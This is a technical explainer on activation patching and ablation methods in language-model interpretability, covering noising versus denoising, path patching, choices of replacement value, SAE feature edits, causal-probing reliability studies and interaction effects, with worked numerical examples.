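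Before any of this, it is worth checking that V takes its donor value when the layer's entire activations, at every position, are replaced with the donor's. It must, because later layers then receive exactly what they receive on the donor sentence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that the same holds for any "complete cut", meaning a set of activations through which every difference between the two inputs has to pass. A mismatch points to a coding error or an incomplete set. In that paper's re-run of a sentiment experiment, replacing all the activations at the adjective and verb positions restored about 120% of the total effect in one of seven models. A complete cut always restores 100%, so some of the difference in that model must have travelled through other positions.

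### What noising and denoising test

If "The keys near the cabinet" is the original input, the third row of the table is noising and the fourth is denoising. *How to use and interpret activation patching* sets out the usual interpretation, that noising tests whether the original value is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The plural-noun feature is partly necessary and partly sufficient, since noising removes three quarters of V and denoising restores half of it.

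The two tests can disagree completely. If the constant in the formula is changed from −1 to −4, V is positive only when p and r are both high, like a logical AND, and it equals 1 on the original sentence. Noising p takes V to zero, but denoising p leaves it at zero because p alone is not enough. An experimenter who ran only the denoising test would conclude that p has no influence.

V acts as an OR if we drop the constant and a later step caps V at 2, because either p or r alone can then raise V to 2. Denoising p restores V completely, while noising p changes nothing because r still keeps V at 2. Noising therefore finds every input to an AND and denoising finds every input to an OR, so it makes sense to run both.

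*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* describes a similar case, in which replacing any one of two or more components flips the output but ablating any one of them does not.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer even though the neuron depends on the head, because the patched value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Denoising only the head does not restore the answer. Late features will therefore tend to look sufficient even when they depend on earlier ones.

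The labels also depend on which input counts as the original. Both sentences about keys are grammatical, and if "The key near the cabinet" were the original, the fourth row would be noising. A paper that reports a feature as "necessary" needs to state the behaviour and the direction of the swap. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) expresses the gap between the two directions exactly, as an interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

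### Separating direct connections from indirect ones

The scores so far measure the total effect of A on B, through every route. To isolate the direct effect, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) recommends changing only the copy of A that B receives, so that any components between A and B still receive A's original value.

Path patching applies this idea. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives the algorithm for attention heads, and it needs little change to work for features. The experimenter runs the model on both inputs and stores all the activations. Then, on the original input, the experimenter sets the sending feature to its donor value, holds the features in between at their original values, and recomputes the receiving feature.

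Suppose the plural-noun feature works partly through an intermediate feature m, which fires at "cabinet" when the subject of the sentence is plural and always equals p in normal runs. We can split the p/2 in the formula accordingly:

V = p/6 + m/3 + r/2 − 1

Noising p and letting m change in response lowers V from 4 to 1, as before. Noising p while holding m at 6 lowers V only to 3, so the direct connection accounts for 1 of the 3 units of the decrease.

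Whether an effect counts as direct depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. The original algorithm recomputes the MLP blocks between sender and receiver, so its "direct" effects include paths through MLPs. With SAE features, the experimenter must also decide whether to hold fixed ε, the activity that the autoencoder fails to capture, because part of the signal may travel through it.

Some papers calculate the indirect effect by subtraction instead of running a separate experiment for it. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's total and direct effects on the output and takes the difference. This is reliable only where the response is close to linear. In the example, subtraction gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is correct. In the AND version, where the constant is −4, the total and direct effects are both 1, so subtraction gives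 an indirect effect of zero, even though changing m alone would still take V from 1 to 0.

Marks and colleagues found intermediate features of roughly this kind in Pythia-70M, using sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. They estimated connections between features from gradients, subtracting the contributions of intermediate features. In one pathway, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. In another, features that detect the clause's boundary help move the number information to the end of the clause. The circuit had 86 nodes and accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance, so it can't include every route.

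In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalized the method to any set of paths. They write out the network's computation so that every path has its own copy of the input, and give the donor input only to the copies for the chosen paths. In a two-layer model, they then studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Their first hypothesis, that the copied content comes straight from the token itself, explained 64.1% of the behaviour, on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as claiming that the heads do not matter. Adding routes through first-layer heads that read the same token raised this to 86.2%.

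### Choices that change the answer

Researchers without a natural second prompt once made one by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this Gaussian noise with token swaps, studying attention heads and MLP blocks, not learned features. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, activity seemed to peak clearly around layer 16 with noise. This peak was two to five times as high as the one from token swaps, which was barely visible. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different sets of heads.

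Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was disrupting the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. The heads that copy the recipient's name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. After a token swap, they attended as strongly as before, but the two names had exchanged roles. Restoring the upstream heads that control them fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name after a swap, but recovered only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks token swaps rather than noise produced the stronger peaks. Still, the results are a good reason to prefer real sentences to noise, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* reported in 2024 that noise had largely gone out of use.

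The results also depend on which token is swapped. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver's name, they missed most of the three heads that copy the recipient's name. When they instead changed the recipient's name and the first mention of the giver, almost every variant of the method found all three. In the sentence about keys, changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" would test how much that noun, rather than "keys", influences the plural-verb feature.

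The measured effect also depends on whether the downstream feature is read before or after its activation threshold. In the table, denoising raises V by 3 before the threshold but by only 2 afterwards, because the first unit of the increase brings V from −1 to zero. If the upstream feature had pushed V down from −1, the reading after the threshold would have stayed at zero and hidden the suppression.

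Zhang and Nanda found the same problem with probabilities, which also cannot fall below zero. One attention head in GPT-2 small makes the model less likely to predict the correct name. In the altered runs, that name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The measured effect was −0.022, too small to meet their cut-off for detection. They did detect the head when they measured the difference between the two names' logits (the model's scores before conversion to probabilities), which have no lower limit.

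Reading a feature's value before the threshold is applied also picks up small changes from unrelated features with similar directions, which the threshold is meant to filter out. But the threshold is part of the autoencoder, not the model, so a change below it can still affect later layers. Reporting both values takes almost no extra computation.

The last choice is how to average across inputs. A signed average can remove effects that the experimenter does not care about. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking which of two animals is bigger. If the dataset also contains the same questions with "smaller", a component that favours common words will help on one version and hurt on the other, so its contribution cancels. Real influences that change direction between contexts also cancel, as with the copying features described earlier. Averaging absolute values keeps these influences,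 but it also turns every random fluctuation into a positive number. A large absolute average with a signed average near zero suggests that the direction of the connection depends on context.

Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate when all their sentences follow one template. Otherwise they add the effects across positions, so opposite effects within one sentence can also cancel.

### Controls for the donor

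A downstream change after a swap might come from the intended difference, from something else in the donor, or from the disturbance itself. Wessel's experiments include controls for each possibility, though they swap the outputs of attention heads rather than features. The model had to continue patterns of arbitrary words that follow either the rule ABA or the rule ABB. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. When Wessel inserted the outputs of 16 heads, recorded on prompts with ten examples, accuracy rose to 56%. Inserting the same heads' outputs from an ABB donor made the model give the ABB answer to the same prompt, while inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads left accuracy below 1%.

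A donor with the same rule but different words shows whether a component carries the rule or the content. Wessel ran this control on the heads thought to represent the rule, using prompts with one example. In Llama 3.1-8B, donors with different words worked as well on ABA as donors with matching words, at 83% each. They gave 69% of the benefit in Gemma 2 2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The heads in those two models therefore seem to also carry some information about particular words.

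These controls are less useful for a single SAE feature, because the donor supplies only one number. Suppose "The boxes near the cabinet" also gives the plural-noun feature a value of 6. Inserting that value into the sentence about keys replaces 6 with 6, so any change in V would indicate a coding error. Inserting it into "The key near the cabinet" has exactly the same effect as inserting the value from "keys". If the feature were 5 on "boxes", inserting that value into the sentence about keys would be a useful test of the slope, since V should fall by 0.5. Donor content matters again when the experimenter swaps a group of features or a whole activation vector.

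Random features are the more useful control for a single feature, but they need to be chosen carefully because most features are off on both sentences. Swapping one of those does nothing, so the control is certain to succeed. For their ablation experiments, Hoang and Chatterjee chose random features with firing rates and average strengths similar to those of the features being tested. In one test, removing nine features selected for a task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. A control for a swap should also match the size of the change, because a feature that differs by 6 between the two sentences can affect V more than one that differs by 0.5.

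### Where replacement breaks down

Many properties, unlike grammatical number, have no natural opposite. A sarcastic review differs from a sincere one in more than sarcasm, and rewriting a sentence usually changes the number of tokens. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that researchers have mostly applied the method to toy tasks where pairs are easy to construct, that more general behaviours may have no suitable pairs, and that each new task requires subjective decisions about what to change. Marks and colleagues used zero ablation instead when they had only single inputs. Zhang and Nanda accept Gaussian noise as an alternative when the tokens cannot be aligned.

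Even a good pair of inputs causes spoofing as well as deletion, because the value from "keys" is false in "The key near the cabinet" and contradicts other evidence that the subject is singular. This may not matter much for ranking components, since counterfactual and optimal ablation agreed closely on GPT-2 small. An experimenter could reduce the contradiction by swapping the plural-noun feature together with any singular-noun feature, but the score would then measure their joint effect rather than the effect of either feature alone.

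Editing one feature can also change others, because feature directions overlap. If a neighbouring feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that of the plural-noun feature, raising the plural-noun feature by 6 adds 1.8 along the neighbour's direction. If a later layer reads the neighbour's direction, its output will change, and the experimenter will attribute that change to the plural-noun feature. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the root-mean-square similarity is at least about 0.02. That minimum would have little effect on any one measurement, so the main concern is a few close neighbours.

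Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a bound on the damage in a simplified linear model. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention grows with the square of the edit's size and with the sum of the squared overlaps between the edited feature and every other feature. They then fine-tuned an autoencoder with a penalty on overlap and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to work with it. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model correctly solved an arithmetic problem about writing letters, but named the writer Aquaman. They report that the penalty made interventions more isolated without a significant loss of accuracy on school mathematics.

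Their method changes the network as well as the autoencoder, so it can't correct a measurement already made on the original model. For an existing model, the experimenter can encode the edited activations again and list every other feature in that layer whose value has changed. If one of those features could plausibly affect V, swapping it separately will show how much of the score it could account for.

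## Direct comparisons of removal and replacement

An edit to a network's internal state can leave some of the original information in place or disturb something else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both faults in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They tested six editing methods, two that remove information and four that replace it.

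The test sentences came from Wikipedia and had a gap in place of the verb, as in "The boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock" because the subject is singular, even though the noun nearest the verb is plural. The edits changed the vector that BERT computes at the gap, one layer at a time, and were meant to either remove the subject's number or switch it. All six methods locate grammatical number with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, rather than with an SAE.

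### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

To score the edits, Canby and colleagues trained a second set of probes on separate sentences. Completeness measures how close the second probe's output comes to the ideal output after the edit. Let p be the probability that this probe gives to "plural". For an edit that should switch a singular subject to plural, the ideal is p = 1, and

completeness = p

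For an edit that should remove the subject's number, the ideal is p = ½, and

completeness = 1 − 2·|p − ½|

Selectivity is one minus the change in the probe output for a property that the edit should leave alone, here the number of the nearby noun ("keys"), scaled so that the largest possible change gives zero. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

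The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. Doing nothing is perfectly selective, for example, but its reliability is zero.

Both removal methods are linear. INLP trains a linear probe for number, deletes the direction the probe uses, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. RLACE searches for the directions whose deletion most hampers a linear probe. AlterRep, also linear, replaces the number by pushing the vector to the other side of each probe's decision boundary. The other three methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) come from research on fooling classifiers. They change the vector slightly, mostly by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe, so that the probe predicts the opposite number.

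Every method has a strength setting. These are the final-layer scores at the setting that gave each method its highest reliability:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based replacement | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based replacement | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
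| PGD | Gradient-based replacement | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

The ranking of the replacement methods depends on the layer. The three gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD reached their best balance of the two scores in layer 4. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer.

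Most pairs of methods in the table differ in several ways at once. INLP and FGSM, for instance, use different kinds of probe and different kinds of edit. Comparing INLP with AlterRep is more informative because both used the same trained classifiers in this study. In the edit rule h′ = h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ, INLP sets v to zero along each direction, while AlterRep gives v the sign that corresponds to the other grammatical number. Any fault in the directions affects both methods. Yet completeness was 0.331 for INLP and 1.000 for AlterRep, while AlterRep's selectivity was only 0.06 lower.

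Canby and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because natural text contains no examples of the removed state. "Boy" can become "boys", but no English sentence has a subject with its number deleted. A probe trained on real sentences is therefore trained only on singular and plural vectors, never on vectors without number.

### How much the result depends on the probes

If the probe is unreliable on vectors that don't encode number, a low completeness score may come from the probe's errors, even when INLP has removed all the information about number.

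A completeness of 0.331 means that, after INLP, the second probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average. About 70% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular, so if INLP had erased all information about number and the probe fell back on this base rate, it would give singular a probability of about 70%, and completeness would be about 0.60. Falling back on the base rate could therefore explain a good part of INLP's shortfall, but not all of it.

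The formula also gives the same score whichever grammatical number the probe predicts. If the probe predicted "singular" with 83% confidence after every edit, whatever the original subject, its output would carry no information about the subject, but INLP would still score about 0.33. If the prediction instead matched the original subject's number, INLP would have failed to remove that information. Examining the probe's predictions for singular and plural subjects separately would distinguish these cases. Some information may really have remained, because the removal methods looked more complete when Canby and colleagues scored the edits with linear probes instead of nonlinear ones, as one would expect if the methods had deleted the linear traces of number and left nonlinear ones.

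AlterRep's perfect score also doesn't show that its edited vectors stay within the natural range. The score is a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so a vector pushed twice as far as any natural plural would score the same as a natural plural. AlterRep uses a strength setting to decide how far the vector moves, so the study gives no direct evidence about counterfactual perturbation, which copies its value from another sentence.

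Canby and colleagues also measured the effect on BERT's behaviour. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep eliminated nearly all of that accuracy at most strength settings. Canby and colleagues cite the larger effects of the more reliable methods as support for their scoring scheme, but replacement would have a larger effect than removal even if both worked perfectly. A perfect replacement should make BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, while a perfect removal should leave it right about half the time, by chance. These behavioural tests also edited only the final layer, where the edited vector goes straight to the part of BERT that predicts the word, so no later layers processed the edit.

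The study covers one model, one task and two properties with two values each. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this and say they deliberately chose a simple, well-studied setting. The INLP–AlterRep comparison is decent evidence that removal can produce states that a trained classifier does not treat as neutral. It is much weaker evidence that replacement gives a more accurate estimate of one feature's influence on another, which the study did not measure.

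### Misleading values in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares removal with replacement by values from real inputs in a larger and more recent model. It covers 46 tasks across language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers picked the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated contribution, then changed the values of those neurons while the model worked on a different task. If the model has separate machinery for each domain, this should hurt performance on other tasks in the same domain but not on tasks in other domains.

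In the main experiments, on six models, the researchers replaced each neuron's value with its value on an altered version of the problem that had a different correct answer. They repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using means and zeros as replacements. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the neurons | Same domain: counterfactual | Same domain: mean | Same domain: zero | Other domains: counterfactual | Other domains: mean | Other domains: zero |
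|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The main finding held under all three methods. In every domain, changing the domain's own neurons damaged its tasks more than changing another domain's neurons did, and more than it damaged other domains' tasks. Only one comparison, for social tasks with other domains' neurons replaced by counterfactual values, was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

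The size of the effects depended on the replacement method. Within a domain, counterfactual values reduced accuracy two to eight times as much as means or zeros did. The researchers expected this, because counterfactual values give the model wrong information. Some finer conclusions also changed with the method. Replacing the values of language neurons with counterfactual ones did 49 times as much damage inside their domain as outside it, compared with only 10 to 12 times for means or zeros. Formal reasoning was the most vulnerable domain with counterfactual values and with means, but language was the most vulnerable with zeros.

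How the researchers chose the neurons probably widened the gap. They ranked neurons with a gradient method that estimates the effect of inserting the counterfactual value, so the top 0.1% are those for which replacement should matter most. If they had ranked neurons by the estimated effect of zeroing, they might have found others with larger losses under zero ablation. Testing the neurons on tasks other than those used to choose them reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

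The losses in other domains also differed between methods. With means or zeros, the loss was 0.6 or 0.7 points whichever neurons the researchers changed, which could simply be the effect of disturbing about 1,800 neurons. With counterfactual values, the loss ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 points. It was probably as low as 0.4 because many language neurons take almost the same value on two versions of an arithmetic problem, so swapping their values changes very little. Zeroing them still removes whatever they contribute to both versions.

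### Zeros against means in task circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two kinds of removal on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers took the top 10% of units by estimated contribution, then kept the units that recurred in at least half of the examples. They zeroed the resulting circuit and calculated its necessity and specificity gap. To calculate necessity, they subtracted the accuracy lost when zeroing a random set of units of the same size and make-up from the accuracy lost when zeroing the circuit, and expressed this difference as a share of the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus its average loss when the other tasks' circuits are ablated.

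They then repeated everything using mean activations, computed over altered versions of the task's prompts. They scored the units with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Circuit units and scoring method | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Specificity gap: zero | Specificity gap: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
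| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions held when the ablation value changed. Under both methods, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were clearly specific. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zeros and means correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) or 0.80 (RelP) for neurons. Individual results changed more than the averages. With RelP, for example, the necessity of neuron circuits in one Llama model fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

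This is reassuring for comparisons between large circuits, but an experimenter testing a single feature can't rely on it heavily. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so two methods will tend to agree about any circuit whose removal destroys performance on the task. The researchers also didn't insert each prompt's own counterfactual values, so the results don't settle whether to use removal or replacement.

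They did test SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, but only by setting them to zero. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with average gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy, respectively. In the indirect-object task, zeroing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt. Because the inserted value was always zero, this large difference came from the choice of features to edit.

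### What a circuit has to do for itself

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit alone reproduces the whole model's performance. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit, measure the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names, and express it as a percentage of the gap in the full model. The paper varies the ablation on this circuit and other published ones, and finds that small, seemingly reasonable changes often give significantly different scores.

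One comparison of seven earlier studies lists six choices that define an ablation test: the size of the units, whether to ablate a unit or a connection, the inserted value, the token positions, whether the edit destroys or restores the original signal, and whether it applies to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the studies made the same set of choices.

They argue that the inserted value matters because it changes what the circuit has to do. Inserting means or values from similar prompts removes only the information that varies between prompts. If every prompt has the same sentence structure, the ablated parts still supply that structure, and the circuit only has to handle the names. With zeros, the circuit has to supply everything. A circuit can therefore score well with one value and badly with another, and both scores can be correct. The documentation circuits in *Circuit Condensation*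 may be a later example. Two of them scored 0.00 when means replaced the values used to find them.

The direction of the edit can affect which connections seem responsible for a result. If an experimenter inserts original values into the circuit's units during a run on an altered prompt, information from the original prompt can leave those units through connections outside the circuit, and the experimenter will wrongly attribute the result to the circuit. Inserting altered values into every connection outside the circuit prevents this.

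### Contrast and level

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* gives exact formulas for the effects of replacement and removal in a simplified network. The network's decision is the sign of an output score s. Each of several components adds βᵢαᵢ(x) to s, where αᵢ(x) is the value of component i on input x and βᵢ is a fixed weight. The rest of s does not depend on these components.

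Replacing component i's value on a receiving input with its value on a donor changes s by

βᵢ × (αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver))

Ablating the component changes s by

−βᵢ × αᵢ(receiver)

The effect of replacing a component depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on its level on the receiving input, so neither effect bounds the other. The proof only requires subtracting one sum from another. The paper's ablations edit the network's weights, which affects every run, but on any one input the edit subtracts exactly the chosen term, as setting that term to zero would.

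The results of the two tests can differ greatly when a pair of components is redundant. Let s = u + w − 5, where the decision is "yes" when s is positive. Both u and w are 6 on input A and 1 on input B.

| Run | u | w | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, untouched | 6 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| B, untouched | 1 | 1 | −3 | No |
| B with u from A | 6 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| B with w from A | 1 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
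| B with u zeroed | 0 | 1 | −4 | No |
| B with w zeroed | 1 | 0 | −4 | No |
| A with u zeroed | 0 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| A with w zeroed | 6 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A with both zeroed | 0 | 0 | −5 | No |

Inserting either component's value from A is enough to flip the decision on B, but zeroing either component alone never flips the decision on A or B. An experimenter would therefore call u decisive after only patching B, but dispensable after only ablating it. Replacing u with its mean of 3.5 also leaves both decisions unchanged, since it gives s = −0.5 on B and 4.5 on A.

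The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Putting B's value of u into A gives s = 2, and the decision stays "yes". This is the OR pattern again, in which denoising finds each component but noising finds neither.

It is just as easy to construct the reverse mismatch, where zeroing a component changes the decision but swapping it does not. Suppose the −5 is k − 13, where k is a third component that equals 8 on both inputs. Swapping k between A and B then changes nothing, but zeroing it on A lowers s from 7 to −1 and flips the decision. This k is like the sentence structure in the circuit tests.

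In real networks, removing one component can change what the others do. The paper includes tests on small transformers trained for an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the simplified model predicted the edited network less accurately when the components interacted more (a rank correlation of −0.83).

### Reading a disagreement

These comparisons measured probe outputs, accuracy or scores for the model's answer, not a later SAE feature. To measure functional connectivity, an experimenter therefore has to compare removal and replacement on the features in question. The experimenter should also record the downstream feature's value for each run, because a yes-or-no result like those in the table doesn't show how much the feature changed.

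The slope, meaning the change in s divided by the change in u, is the first thing to check. In the two-component example, replacing u on input B changes both u and s by 5, while zeroing u changes both by −1. The slope is 1 in both cases, and it is the same on either input and for any inserted value. The tests lead to different decisions only because they change u by different amounts. When the raw scores differ but the slopes agree, the two methods give the same estimate of the connection's strength over the ranges they covered.

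If the slopes differ, either the response is nonlinear over the range that includes both edits, or its slope depends on the input. The difference could come from the downstream feature's ordinary activation threshold or from a hidden pathway that only zero ablation switches on. Inserting several values between the feature's natural values and zero shows where the slope changes. If it changes within the natural range, the change is part of how the network normally works, and one number will not describe the connection. If it changes only below that range, the zero-ablation result applies to deleting the feature but not to its usual influence.

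A feature can have a strong replacement effect and a weak ablation effect just because its value is low on the receiving input, so this pattern does not show that the feature is a backup. For example, zeroing u on B has little effect because u is already low there. Ablating the feature on the donor input checks for this. Zeroing u on A lowers s by 6, which is a large effect, but the decision does not change because w still supports it.

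When ablating a feature has a strong effect and replacing its value has none, the natural next step is to try another donor input. If the feature has the same value on both inputs, as k does, the swap changes nothing and so can't test the feature's influence. A third input on which k is naturally lower would provide a test. If no natural input has a lower value of k, zeroing k still predicts the effect of deleting it, but k has no normal variation whose influence could be measured.

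## Interactions and compensation between features

A feature's influence can depend on the state of the rest of the network. In the sentences about keys, swapping the plural-noun feature's value changed the plural-verb feature by 3 units when the other signs of a plural subject were present, but by only 2 when they were absent. A single influence score therefore combines a feature's own effect with the effect of its surroundings. Swapping values in both directions provides the measurements needed to separate the two.

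### The pure effect and the interaction

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues take the separation from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's total effect among the paths through which it acts. They start from the fact that the residual stream carries information around every component. When a component M is patched, the information that bypasses M therefore still comes from the receiving input, and later layers combine it with M's patched output.

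Write Y(rest, M) for the output, with 1 for original values and 0 for altered ones. Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 0) are the two untouched runs, Y(1, 0) is the noising run and Y(0, 1) is the denoising run. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Noising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

The difference between them is the interaction:

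INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

so that NIE = PIE + INT. The algebra is only a cancellation. What matters is the interpretation: INT is the extra effect that M's original value has when the rest of the network also has its original values. The terms need care, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, used the name for the quantity called PIE here.

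The first two rows of this table apply the formulas to logic gates whose two inputs are M and the rest. The last two rows use the plural-verb feature V from the earlier example.

| Downstream quantity | Y(1, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(0, 0) | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| V before the threshold | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
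| V after the threshold | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

For the AND, the entire effect is interaction, since M does nothing without its partner. For the OR, M is sufficient alone, and the interaction cancels its effect in the noising score. In the last row, the plural-noun feature and the other signs of a plural add up before V's threshold, so the interaction comes only from the threshold.

Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on the choice of baseline. If the two sentences swap roles, the old noising score, with its sign reversed, becomes the pure effect, while INT stays the same. When both inputs are ordinary sentences, there is no strong reason to treat either score as the feature's true influence.

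An interaction can also mislead an automated search. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that restores the inputs of an AND one at a time. Restoring the first input changes nothing, so the algorithm discards that input as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then completes the AND, so the algorithm keeps only the second. If the search started with the second input, it would keep only the first.

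### Why similar inputs help

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ (change in M) × (change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature)

The two changes are the distances that M's output and the bypass move between the two inputs. Curvature is the largest second derivative of the output, in any direction, over the region spanned by the four runs. The interaction is zero if M doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects add.

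If an output is the product of two numbers, m and b, and both rise from 1 to 3, PIE is 2 and INT is 4. If both rise only from 1 to 2, PIE and INT are both 1. Halving the changes halves the pure effect but quarters the interaction, so using inputs that are closer together reduces the interaction faster than the effect under study.

The limit assumes a smooth downstream function. The usual operations inside current transformers are smooth, but an SAE feature read after its activation threshold is not. The top-32 cut-off in Geneformer's autoencoders is worse because it can turn a tiny upstream change into a large jump. An experimenter relying on the limit should read the downstream feature before the cut-off.

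To see how much interactions matter in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by average noising score and again by average denoising score. These are the rank correlations for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Change in the altered prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names trade places | 0.919 |
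| Greater-than | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Different names replace all the names | 0.509 |

In larger models the agreement was sometimes much worse, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task with altered names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. The greater-than result also shows that the number of changed words is a poor measure of how close two inputs are. Those prompts differ by two digits, but the limit depends on how far the activations move.

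Close inputs can also hide parts of the circuit. When the names only trade places, the interaction nearly vanishes, but the noising ranking leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5), ranks second when different names replace all the originals. These heads help detect that a name has been repeated, and both versions of the closer pair contain a repeated name, so the swap reduces the interaction by testing less of the circuit.

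Benchmarks can also hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from program code, whose correct circuits are known. Of 129 such networks, 99 had essentially no interaction in any component on any input pair, so good results on them are weak evidence that a method handles interactions.

### Five heads in one circuit

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is the best place to study individual interactions because earlier researchers worked out by hand what its 26 heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with all the names in the original prompt replaced by different ones in the second. The scores are changes in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names.

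| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the recipient's name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the recipient's name | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the correct name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

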